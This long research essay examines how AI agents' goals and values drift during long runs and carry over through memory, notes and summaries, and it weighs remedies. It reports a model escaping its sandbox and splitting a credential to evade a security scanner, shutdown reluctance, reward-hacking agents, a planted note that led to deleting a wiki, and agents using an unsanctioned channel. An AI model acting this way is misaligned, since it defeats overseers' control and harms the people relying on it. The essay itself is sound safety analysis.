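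The reasoner becomes eight times as incoherent, but its error halves, so the foundation should prefer the long version. Averaging four independent long runs reduces the variance from 16 to 4 and the error from 20 to 8. Averaging four short runs only reduces the error from 40 to 37, because nearly all of them err in the same direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they used the probabilities the models assigned to each option. On SWE-bench, where an agent fixes real software problems, they recorded which tests the repaired code passed. In both cases, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. On SWE-bench, o3-mini started out the most coherent but lost coherence fastest. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same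 error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones were more accurate.

They found the same pattern in multiple-choice questions about safety, such as whether a model objects to disconnection. They also asked the questions without options. This version has no correct answer to measure bias against, so they converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning and measured how far apart the vectors were. The vectors were further apart when the models reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently in nearly every sample.

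Because models reason longest about the hardest questions, Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question, split at the median length. The longer answers were still much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Question difficulty can't explain that, but an early mistake might, since it could make an attempt both longer and more erratic.

Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, made every model except Sonnet 4 slightly *more* coherent, perhaps because it leaves room to correct errors. This comparison is more relevant to a principal choosing a time limit, and it is mild evidence against a tight one. Allowing plenty of time but discarding unusually long attempts could make the remaining errors more alike and harder to average out. If the longer half of attempts is as accurate as the shorter half and more of its error is random, it probably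 has less bias.

For o4-mini on GPQA, averaging up to 32 answers cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged, much as theory predicts. A model that only returns answers can use this method, but an agent that acts in the world usually can't, because it can't undo its earlier attempts. This is a reason to delegate reasoning without delegating action.

More capable models also have this problem. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest, though the trend there was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got bigger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it steadily, and incoherence rose with every step. Small errors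 accumulate unless something corrects them, much as in the random walk.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure will more often resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. It's doubtful how far this applies to delegated deliberation. Their tasks have right answers, and they believe the training objective for such tasks roughly matches what people want. Where the objective is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. Training on moral questions may well be such a case.

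The measure also compares separate runs, so it can miss a goal that is stable within each one. If thirty people each spent a year in a different library and came back with thirty different, firmly held philosophies, their answers would scatter. The measure would count their errors as highly incoherent, even though each person now pursued one thing consistently. A principal who delegated to only one of them would get that person's philosophy. Carlsmith's worry that the order of one's reading might decide one's values is about this kind of scatter.

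### Keeping a goal under pressure

Arike and colleagues set up a situation in which a model could give up one goal for another, something test questions can't show. Their agent managed investments for a fictional firm and was given a written goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented three months, the agent read prices, news and emails and then traded. Some shares served its goal and others served a rival goal, usually profit.

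In one version, the agent received news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders. None of these messages contained an explicit instruction to change its goal. Once it started buying the wrong shares, it also received news articles that praised the fund's strategy.

The drift score compares how the agent spends its budget with and without pressure. If it spends 80% on stocks that serve its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. An agent that does better under pressure scores zero. Because scores can't be negative, chance variation gives even an agent that hasn't drifted a positive average score, which makes small scores hard to interpret. For example, an agent whose spending on these stocks is equally likely to be ten percentage points above or below its usual level would average 0.05. Most of the scores that Arike and colleagues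 found under pressure were too large for this to matter.

The tests covered four models from 2024, now mainly of historical interest. When the instructions simply stated the goal and emails pressed for the opposite, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding a few sentences to the instructions to tell the agent that this was its only goal removed nearly all of the drift.

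A harder version used the same forceful wording but added a detour. The agent first had to make money for up to 64 steps, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then return to its real goal. This resembles a mechanism from the theory of value change, in which a means gradually turns into an end. Longer detours produced more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with detours of about 90,000 tokens. Its only serious lapse came after the longest detour combined with hostile emails, when it failed to sell many of the shares it had bought for profit (a score of 0.72 on a separate measure). All the models were better at avoiding new bad purchases than at selling shares they already owned.

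Further tests suggest that drift grew because of the record of the detour, not because some of the agents had learned to value money. When Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with a single token repeated to the same length, the agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its past actions with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings, and the models that had drifted most before tended to drift most again. When they cleared the record of the detour but left the agent with the same shares, drift no longer increased with the length of the detour.

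The agents therefore seem to have copied patterns in the record they were given. After 32 rounds of buying for profit, a 33rd is the natural continuation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was likewise less reliable when it continued from GPT-4o mini's record instead of its own. The random-string test is "only suggestive evidence", in the paper's words, because most of its correlations were not statistically significant. If the copying explanation is right, the danger depends less on how long an agent has thought than on how much of its own past behaviour it can see and how uniform that behaviour is.

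At the end of each run, the researchers also asked the agent what goal it was following. The answers generally agreed with its trading. After a detour without hostile emails, drifting agents mostly described a mixture of the two goals. With the emails, some named the rival goal outright, GPT-4o mini most often. These answers are better evidence of value change than the trades are, though an agent that has just spent a long time making money may only be describing its recent activity. An agent's account of itself can also be wrong. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes a recurring mismatch between what agents said they would do and what they did.

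The trading agents' goals also came from a few sentences in a prompt, which the agents could ignore. The values that matter most for a long deliberation are the dispositions a model gets from training. These are in its parameters, which stay the same however much it reads or writes during a run, so they are probably harder to dislodge. Arike and colleagues did not test these dispositions, or models that reason at length before acting. They advise against using the trading task to compare later models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

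Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, argues that goal drift covers two separate failures. An agent may forget its goal, or it may remember the goal but lose track of what it refers to. For example, a trading agent could forget about emissions, or it could remember them but mix up which companies pollute. A reminder might fix the first failure but not the second.

Arjmandi tested whether an agent keeps to its plan in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. The system uses ordinary code to store the plan outside the language model. The agent never abandoned the plan when this store was switched on, and abandoned it at practically every step when the store was off. The difference is not very surprising, because with the store off, the system worked out the plan in the background and never showed it to the agent, which could hardly have followed it. The result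 also rests on one game and two usable runs, and the agent completed no levels in any of the 52 runs.

### Preferences that appear with more thought

The best-known result about longer reasoning and values is about a model's willingness to be switched off. Gema and colleagues used an existing set of questions. In one, the model reads that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, and has to say whether it is okay with that. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as it reasoned for longer.

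Without reasoning, the model tended to deny having any feelings on the matter. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it often examined itself and reported something like reluctance. The model may have had this preference all along, with the quick answers hiding it, or the reasoning may have produced it. The model may also simply have been imitating human writing, in which long passages of introspection tend to arrive at a fear of ending.

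With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4's responses already expressed some preference for continuing to operate, but framed it in terms of usefulness. With more reasoning, the responses became more emotional. This change is better explained by long reasoning gradually revealing an existing preference than by it creating a new one, but a change in style alone would explain it equally well. The responses often included doubts about whether the preference was real or only simulated, which Gema and colleagues take to distinguish it from more worrying kinds of self-preservation.

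Other models did not show the same trend. OpenAI's o3 became slightly more willing to be turned off, rising from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 stayed at 71% or 72%. The researchers singled out these questions because they showed clear trends. Most of the other safety tasks showed flat or noisy results, and with 15 tasks and several models, a few trends should appear by chance. The researchers describe the effect as specific to certain models and tasks.

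On some questions about accepting correction and changes to their training, several models gave worse answers as soon as they reasoned at all, but further reasoning made little difference. This looks like values quickly settling into a fixed state. If so, capping reasoning at 4,000 tokens would work no better than capping it at 16,000, and the principal would have to forbid written reasoning altogether to get back the answers the models gave without it. Those answers might not be more honest if reasoning only reveals what the model was already inclined to choose.

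Existing preferences may have affected the trading task too. The emails worked best when they appealed to traits that developers train into their models, such as helpfulness. For example, an agent was more likely to abandon its emissions goal if a stakeholder explained how higher returns would help pension funds than if the stakeholder bluntly demanded them. Agents also drifted more easily from profit toward lower emissions than the reverse. Arike and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the models' own leanings or to differences between the two sets of emails. But some of what they score as drift may be a return to older and more deeply trained habits, which a principal might even welcome.

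*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to look for such differences. A model first rates whether advice to a user in a given situation should encourage or discourage each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. It then writes a quick reply to the user and, separately, a reply after four steps of written reasoning. If the slower reply is closer to the stated values, the reasoning has helped the model act on them. If it is further away, either the reasoning has led the model away from those values or they were never a good guide to its behaviour. Four steps are too few to draw conclusions about months of thought, but the same comparison would work with longer reasoning.

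How an agent is treated during a run may also affect the attitudes it expresses. Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, study what they call preference drift in AI agents, and quote a note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote for its future self. The note contains a warning about arbitrarily enforced rules, a plea to "remember the feeling of having no voice", and advice to carry out the task as given. The agent's work might therefore show no change, even though its notes would probably alarm someone who read them.

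### Runs of hours and days

A reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens is roughly 12,000 words. The longest trading runs were about as long as a novel. Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, had runs of more than 20 million tokens. Its makers, Backlund and Petersson, found that results varied greatly between runs and that some agents fell into "meltdown" loops.

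The breakdowns in Vending-Bench had no clear connection with how full the agent's context was (the text a model can take into account at one time). *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns against confusing three things that often have similar names: the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and whether a system remembers anything between sessions. The Vending-Bench results give a principal no reason to expect that stopping each run just before the context fills up would prevent breakdowns. Because the breakdowns happen at irregular times, they are closer to a hazard rate than to steady drift, though they are failures of competence and not necessarily of values.

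An agent stuck in a loop is at least easy to notice. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* describes an agent that had to calculate an average profit. It found the right figure in the first few turns, then reread the same file and repeated the same calculation until it reached its turn limit. Similar repetition appeared in several models. The extra turns did not change the agent's goal, and stopping it early would have lost nothing.

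By late 2026, people were giving models much larger tasks than the 2025 tests, which included counting fruit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. That figure is clock time, so we can't tell from it how long any single chain of reasoning was.

The most informative account of long runs is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It describes one of the company's internal models, which was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. While a limited group of staff used the model, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, and paused access.

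In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model for a public competition. Its users had told it to post results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the competition's rules asked entrants to submit them on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the competition's rules. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off the public internet, found one, and posted the result. Earlier models had given up at this point.

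In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt because the model's code contained an access credential. The model then split the credential in two, disguised the halves and put them back together while the program ran. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner.

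Neither case looks much like a change of goal. The model stuck to its task, and what gave way were the restrictions on how to do it. Longer runs were more dangerous here because they allowed more attempts. A model that quits after ten minutes never finds a weakness that takes an hour to find, even if its values are exactly the same. A limit on time would have prevented the GitHub post, but so would a sandbox without the weakness, and a model with perfectly stable values could still do the same thing next time. (How far a narrow task can prevent this is a separate matter, particularly when the work is hard to check.)

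OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This fits the trading experiments, where drift had more to do with forgetting an instruction than with acquiring a new value. The result may be the same for the user, but repeating the instruction can help a model that has forgotten it and won't help one that has come to reject it.

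OpenAI gave no figures for how fast memory declined or how much the training helped, so its account is evidence for the direction of the effect but not for any particular time limit. It also introduced a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the first several weeks.

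Models may also shift toward caution. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists "caution that builds up" among the behaviour patterns that users may need to deal with, which suggests that the model becomes more careful as a run goes on. A company might welcome this in an agent that can delete files. It could be a problem for the foundation, though, because a reasoner that grew a little warier with every proposal it read could end up recommending the least adventurous of the 32 programmes.

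### Would the principal approve?

None of these experiments measured whether a principal would endorse the change. Hägele and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as error, and Gema and colleagues count any reluctance to be switched off as worse. In the trading task, every move toward the rival goal counts as drift, whatever the reason for it. An agent might buy more profitable shares because an email truthfully explained that the fund's policy was about to ruin thousands of pensioners. It would get the same score as an agent that copied its last 32 trades, even though the firm might approve of only the first agent's behavior.

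This is reasonable when the goal is an instruction and the question is whether the agent obeys. But in a long deliberation the principal wants some changes and not others, so a measure of distance from the starting point alone will give the best and worst reasoners equally bad scores. These results also can't be used to estimate the hazard rate *h*, because they don't separate unendorsed changes from the rest.

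A better experiment could begin by asking a model many short questions, worded in different ways, to help identify the preferences it already shows before it thinks for long. The model would then spend days on a question that involves a real conflict of values and answer the short questions again. Repeating this in several independent runs would distinguish a consistent shift from random variation. People acting as the principal would read how each change came about and decide whether they accepted it. The reading would be the difficult part, because they would need help to follow several days of reasoning, and the obvious source of help is another language model.

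## Does a fresh start for each task remove the change?

A language model's parameters normally stay the same during a run, so any change a long run makes to its aims must be in the text it has read and written. If the principal stops the run and gives the model its next task with an empty context, called a *fresh start*, the original reasoner should be back. A fresh start would almost completely undo value change if nothing passed from one run to the next, but most systems carry over a lot of information because an agent that remembers nothing is not very useful.

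### How a change outlives its run

Many agents write notes that the surrounding software loads at the start of every later run. Agents that work together also read one another's files, code and messages. When a run gets too long for the context, the software replaces the older part with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Developers may also start training a model every few days on its recent conversations and work. That would change the parameters, so emptying the context would no longer bring back the original model.

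Chen and colleagues point out that software can carry a very long task through a short context by repeatedly summarising, so a limit on each run does not necessarily limit the total.

Suppose the foundation allows its reasoner one hour per question, asks 100 questions in a row, and faces a hazard rate of 0.001 per hour. With a fresh start each time, each answer has a 0.1% chance of coming from a changed reasoner, so the foundation can expect 0.1 such answers. If the reasoner instead starts each question by reading its notes from the previous one, and any change always carries over through those notes, the hundredth answer has a risk of almost 10%. The expected number of affected answers is then about five, or about 50 times as many under the same one-hour limit.

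A changed run's notes won't always change the runs that read them. Let *R* be the average number of later runs that one changed run changes directly. If *R* is below 1, a single change affects 1/(1 − *R*) runs on average, counting the first. That is two runs if *R* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the change can keep spreading. When each run has only one successor, *R* can't exceed 1. But if a thousand copies read the same memory, and a bad note has a 0.5% chance of changing each of them, *R* is 5.

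*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) followed changes of this kind from one run into another. In one case, a coding agent's prompt makes it see a folder of wiki pages as a security risk. Its user asks only for an analysis of a settings file, so the agent has no permission to delete anything, and the folder isn't in its copy of the project anyway. It writes a note to its memory saying that the folder should be deleted. A second agent then starts with a neutral prompt and the job of committing some changes to the project. This agent can delete files. It has read the note, so when it notices the folder, it deletes the only copy of the team's operating instructions.

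The second agent trusted the note as it would have trusted a useful one, and it had no objection to the wiki. A fresh start can therefore restore a reasoner's original values without restoring its original behaviour.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Newer models do much better in the trading experiment on goal drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested models from 2025 that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Qwen3-235B. The agents had to maximize profit for 30 steps while messages pressed them to care about the environment. Their drift at step *t* was

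GD(*t*) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*)/*B*,

where *S* is the money in shares that serve the goal, *M* is the money in shares that serve the rival goal, and *B* is the whole budget. An agent with everything in the right shares scores 0, and one with everything in the wrong shares scores 1. With 80% in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones, the score is 0.2. Only current holdings count, so an agent that strays can get back to zero by correcting itself.

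In ten runs with different random seeds, the newer models showed practically no drift. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had the newer models continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, generally drifted further. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the original goal. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Every model continued the same transcript, so the result shows that drift can pass to a stronger model, but not how often this happens.

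Replacing a reasoner with a better one may therefore not help a principal if the new one reads everything the old one did.

In a harder version, the agents had to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 steps, as a means to later profit, and then switch to pursuing profit when they detected that they had passed a threshold. GPT-4o mini ran this first phase and ten more steps before a newer model took over. After the 16-step phase, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently returned to zero within ten steps. After the 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did.

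Most of the other models named the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but kept the green shares they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told the agents to use the whole budget. Keeping inherited shares is still a much milder failure than adopting a new goal. The foundation's reasoner might judge new proposals by the right standard but leave its predecessor's shortlist unchanged.

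Reasoning before acting helped some models in some tests. In the 16-step takeover, it helped Gemini but not Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers rewrote an agent's goal after 15 steps, however, the standard Claude model kept following the old goal, while the reasoning version switched to the new one. Resistance to drift also did not depend much on how well a model obeys its written instructions when a user contradicts them. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on a test of this and still inherited drift.

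The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most of the newer models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The agent was instructed to put insured patients first but pressured to treat the sickest first. An agent that gave in was scored as having drifted, though many principals would endorse that change.

### What a short note can pass on

A note may be only a few sentences long, unlike a transcript, which passes on everything. In Hall and Nguyen's study of overwork, which produced Gemini's gloomy letter to its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarised technical documents in 3,680 sessions. For half of the agents, a manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. For the rest, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds, saying only that it still didn't fully meet the rubric. The agents then rated political statements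 from 1 to 7.

Repeated rejection made them slightly more doubtful that the system they worked in was legitimate. The largest change was on whether society needs radical restructuring. The average shifts were about 2–5% of the scale. Unequal pay and a curt manager made little difference.

In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote a short note for a future instance of themselves, and new agents read the notes before doing the easy version of the job. On average, those who read notes from the rejected agents also became more doubtful, even though their own manager had treated them well. Most of the notes described the working conditions and rarely mentioned politics, so a filter for political opinions would have let them through.

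These are answers to a survey, and the researchers asked for the notes. Some of the agents' writing also showed they knew they were in a study. The agents may have been playing a resentful worker, though that would matter little to a principal if the role influenced later decisions.

Even an accurate note can influence unrelated decisions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's thrift, impatience or taste for risk, then set them tasks where these were irrelevant. Depending on the model, the agents chose worse tool settings in 38–83% of cases, compared with 5–12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined the tasks to provoke this effect, so ordinary rates are probably lower. But a note that the foundation's director dislikes waste could make the foundation's reasoner favour cheap research programmes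 for years.

There is also evidence that a fresh start removes most of a change even when notes survive. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade the agents to write code just to pass that test. Some agents first saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen the cheat and 32% if it had not. With 168 agents in each group, a gap that small could easily be chance.

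Nobody had asked those agents to pass the cheat on, and a coding trick may be easier to leave behind than an attitude.

A shared record was much more dangerous. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did after seeing an accepted cheat in their team's record. Marking cheats as rejected didn't solve the problem. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid did not test deleting rejected cheats from the record, which seems the obvious next step.

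Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, but none of the agents' 3,055 submissions on another was a cheat. Models differed just as much. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So *R* depends on both the model and the task, and a principal can't take its value from someone else's experiment.

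### Rules lost in a summary

Compaction can also drop things the principal wanted to keep. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and then a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in the context. After one round of compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. In a separate test, the rate reached 78% after four rounds.

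The model GLM-5.1 always followed the rule in a long, uncompressed context, so the length of the context did not cause the violations. It broke the rule 60% of the time when it worked from a summary that left the rule out, and putting the rule back into the summary reduced that rate to zero. The violation rate also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by another model, DeepSeek.

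Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, compared with 6 points for rules that training already instils, such as not deleting a live database. This goal drift came from losing an instruction, not from a change in values.

Chen got violations back to zero by reinserting the rule after every compaction, using about 47 tokens. This works only for rules that someone can state in a sentence or two. The foundation could easily restate its budget limit, but its idea of what counts as a benefit to patients might be spread over weeks of conversation with the reasoner.

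### Do long-term goals spread by themselves?

So far, the changes have passed from run to run mostly by accident. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Alex Mallen argued that some values are especially likely to spread because they give the agent a reason to spread them. An agent with a goal for the next ten years can get more done if tomorrow's copy shares that goal, while an agent that only wants to finish today's task doesn't care what tomorrow's copy wants. Even if long-term goals are rare at first, they will be overrepresented among the values that agents deliberately write into memory.

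Mallen's example is an AI system that sometimes dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. Most of the time it makes a small adjustment and forgets the matter. Occasionally it leaves a prominent note in a memory that people can't read, so that later instances will care more. As the notes build up, the concern could grow into a lasting goal that justifies secretly interfering with the training of future models. Tests before release would miss this because the goal didn't exist yet, and months of accumulated memory are hard to simulate.

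Mallen called the risk speculative. There were no clear examples at the time, and it wasn't obvious what kind of memory the values would spread through.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a follow-up from May 2026, was more confident. By then it could cite an episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, a trait that had spread through what the chatbot could read online. The essay calls spread during use the most plausible near-term way for an AI system to become consistently hostile to its developers, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time. An AI that becomes hostile only after training and testing doesn't have to hide its hostility during them.

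The essay therefore asked companies to assess whether a model's motivations will last, not just what they are at release. Of the five companies' reports it examined, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed the danger. That report's main reassurance was that Mythos was not good enough at long, stealthy plans. The essay largely accepted this but expected it to stop being true soon. It also criticized Anthropic's overall risk assessment for never mentioning the subject again.

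The results of Das and colleagues fit the argument about long-term goals fairly well. When the first agent's prompt stated a bad goal, the goal reached a later agent and led it to act in more than half of the runs. When the prompt described only what the agent valued, without mentioning a goal or memory, this happened in nearly a fifth. Where later runs kept adding to the memory, the goal still affected behaviour after 100 sessions of unrelated tasks in most cases. But the researchers had searched for prompts that would produce the behaviour, and it never occurred without such a prompt. The experiment shows that a goal can survive a fresh start once an agent has it, but does not measure how often agents acquire one.

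Ideas designed to spread do less well than one might fear. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used repeated selection to develop messages that persuade agents to adopt an idea and pass it on. Some messages got into agents' memory files and so remained after the agents' context was wiped. A love of whales generally spread better than a belief in AI supremacy, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. The warning might not help against the note about the wiki, which looked like ordinary advice and didn't ask anyone to copy it.

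Agents can also build a communication channel that nobody gave them. Redwood Research reports that in a July 2026 security incident, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

### What the remedies cost

Wiping everything after each task is the safest remedy, but it destroys what the reasoner has learned. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured the loss from an almost complete wipe in 56 small puzzle worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and remembered them all. In another, eight agents played one life each and left the next a note of at most 300 characters, enough to state all the rules of any one world.

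All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience. For most models, the eighth agent in the chain was only about as good as the single agent in its fourth life. The loss was greatest in worlds that a model could barely work out. If a rule takes several lives to recognise, no agent in the chain sees enough to write it down.

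Further conditions showed where the loss came from. These results are for one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in the ten worlds where it lost most.

| What each new agent receives | Average score in lives 5–8, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Everything, because one agent plays all eight lives | 4.24 |

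Replacing the agent causes no loss if the new one can read the full record, and most of the loss comes from summarising summaries. Unfortunately, the full record also led Qwen3-235B to continue another model's drift. Liu's records contained what the agents saw and did, but not their reasoning. Drift in the earlier trading experiment seemed to come from copying past actions, so a principal might hand over the observations without the choices, though none of these experiments tested that. The foundation's new reasoner would then get the proposals and the answers to factual queries, but not the old rankings.

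A wipe also has to be complete. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool, the agents wrote their goals to ordinary files. Later agents often failed to find these files, but in about one run in ten they still picked up the goal and acted on it.

Mallen suggests the less drastic option of keeping several separate memories. If the foundation divides its runs evenly among ten memories, a bad note in one can reach at most a tenth of the runs, as long as the agents don't also share files. But each memory then holds only a tenth of the experience. Liu's results suggest that this would matter little when one run is enough to learn a lesson, and much more when the lesson depends on comparing many runs.

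Readable notes keep more of the learning, and people or other models can check them. But they may put a developer at a disadvantage if memories stored as numbers, which people can't read, work better. The checking is also unreliable. In the experiments with planted goals, an AI auditor that read each note before it was stored cut the spread of those goals by about half. It did best with openly harmful goals and worst with notes that looked like ordinary office policy, because it saw only the note and couldn't tell whether the policy was sensible.

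Another approach is to measure what an edit does to the agent. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, trained a simple model to score changes in agents' instruction files for one trait, a tendency to seek sensitive data. The model got the direction of the change right for about 91% of 68 edits. This helps with a trait someone has thought of in advance, but a principal would need labelled examples for every kind of change that might matter.

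The last remedy is for the foundation to keep a copy of the reasoner in its initial state, regularly ask it and the working reasoner the same questions, and look for answers that differ. This leaves the working reasoner's memory intact, so the remedy doesn't directly reduce competence. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes a suitable design for testing whether an agent's tendency to agree with a user persists. In that design, a second session never sees the first conversation, so any difference must have come through the saved files.

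Rare changes take many questions to detect. If a change shows up in only one answer in a hundred, the foundation needs about 300 questions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and it would have to repeat the test as the memory grew. The initial copy can also monitor the working reasoner's daily work, but without the same memory it may not understand that work. If the working reasoner drops programme 7 because of something it learned three months ago, the monitor can't tell whether the reason is good until it reads the notes, and then it is no longer starting fresh.

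## Does a narrow task keep values from changing?

Separate memories and a reserve copy of the reasoner can limit or reveal a change in its values after it happens. A narrower task might prevent the change. For example, a reasoner that spends all its time checking the statistics of clinical trials seems unlikely to become a fanatic.

But a task can have a narrow subject and still allow broad means. When OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox to post a result, its whole job was to train a small language model faster, but it could write and run its own code.

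### Four kinds of narrowness

The foundation could narrow its reasoner's task by limiting the subject, the permitted means, the outcomes that earn reward, or how hard the reasoner has to optimize.

| What the foundation limits | Example | What the reasoner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | It only checks the statistics in the 32 proposals | Break into a hospital's computers to get better data |
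| Means | It reads the proposals and returns a number from 1 to 32 | Spend a year thinking about what medicine is for |
| Rewarded outcomes | Reviewers score its assessment the same day, and nothing later counts | Flatter the reviewers |
| Demand for optimization | It looks for any programme that is probably among the ten best | Change its mind about what makes a programme good |

A system can have some of these limits without the others. A chess program works on a very narrow subject and has few means of acting, but it searches as hard as it can for the best move.

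A reasoner's values can change even if its means of acting are restricted, just as someone locked in a library with only a pencil can still lose their religion. It could also acquire long-term aims from something it reads, even if it is rewarded only for short-term outcomes.

A narrow subject and a modest demand are more likely to prevent change during the thinking itself. If conflicts between values set off systematization, as Ngo suggests, a reasoner that only checks statistics will encounter few of them. A modest demand can also help a reasoner avoid them. Suppose programme 7 does well whether the foundation counts years of life, relief from pain or the number of people helped. A reasoner that only needs a good programme can return 7 and stop. A reasoner that must find the best one may first have to decide which measure is right, and deciding that could change its values.

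### Tasks with an end

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly the full range of problems that people can. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task-directed AGI as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. Bostrom calls this a *genie*, in contrast to a *sovereign*, which pursues long-term goals in the world by itself. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of an AI that has to paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars.

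A genie can ask its user what an order means, before it starts and while it works. This could help prevent value change as well as misunderstandings. For example, the foundation's reasoner can ask the directors how much weight to give to pain instead of deciding alone, but only if it notices that its ranking depends on that weight.

It is hard to give an AI a task that really ends. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* gives the example of an AI ordered to plan how to collect 10,080 paperclips. The AI might collect them and then carry on, building sensors in case it has miscounted and making spare paperclips in case some get lost, because each precaution slightly raises its chance of success. The paper proposes requiring only a 90% chance of success, so that the AI stops once it reaches that level, although it would still look for loopholes. Quantilizers, which choose at random among fairly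 good options, are another way to limit optimization. Any such limit also has to apply inside the system, because a modest order achieves little if the reasoner passes part of the work to a process that tries as hard as it can.

The foundation could ask for a programme with at least a 90% chance of being among the ten best, but the reasoner would still have to judge what "best" means. If its idea of a good programme has changed, it will stop just as soon but choose the wrong programme.

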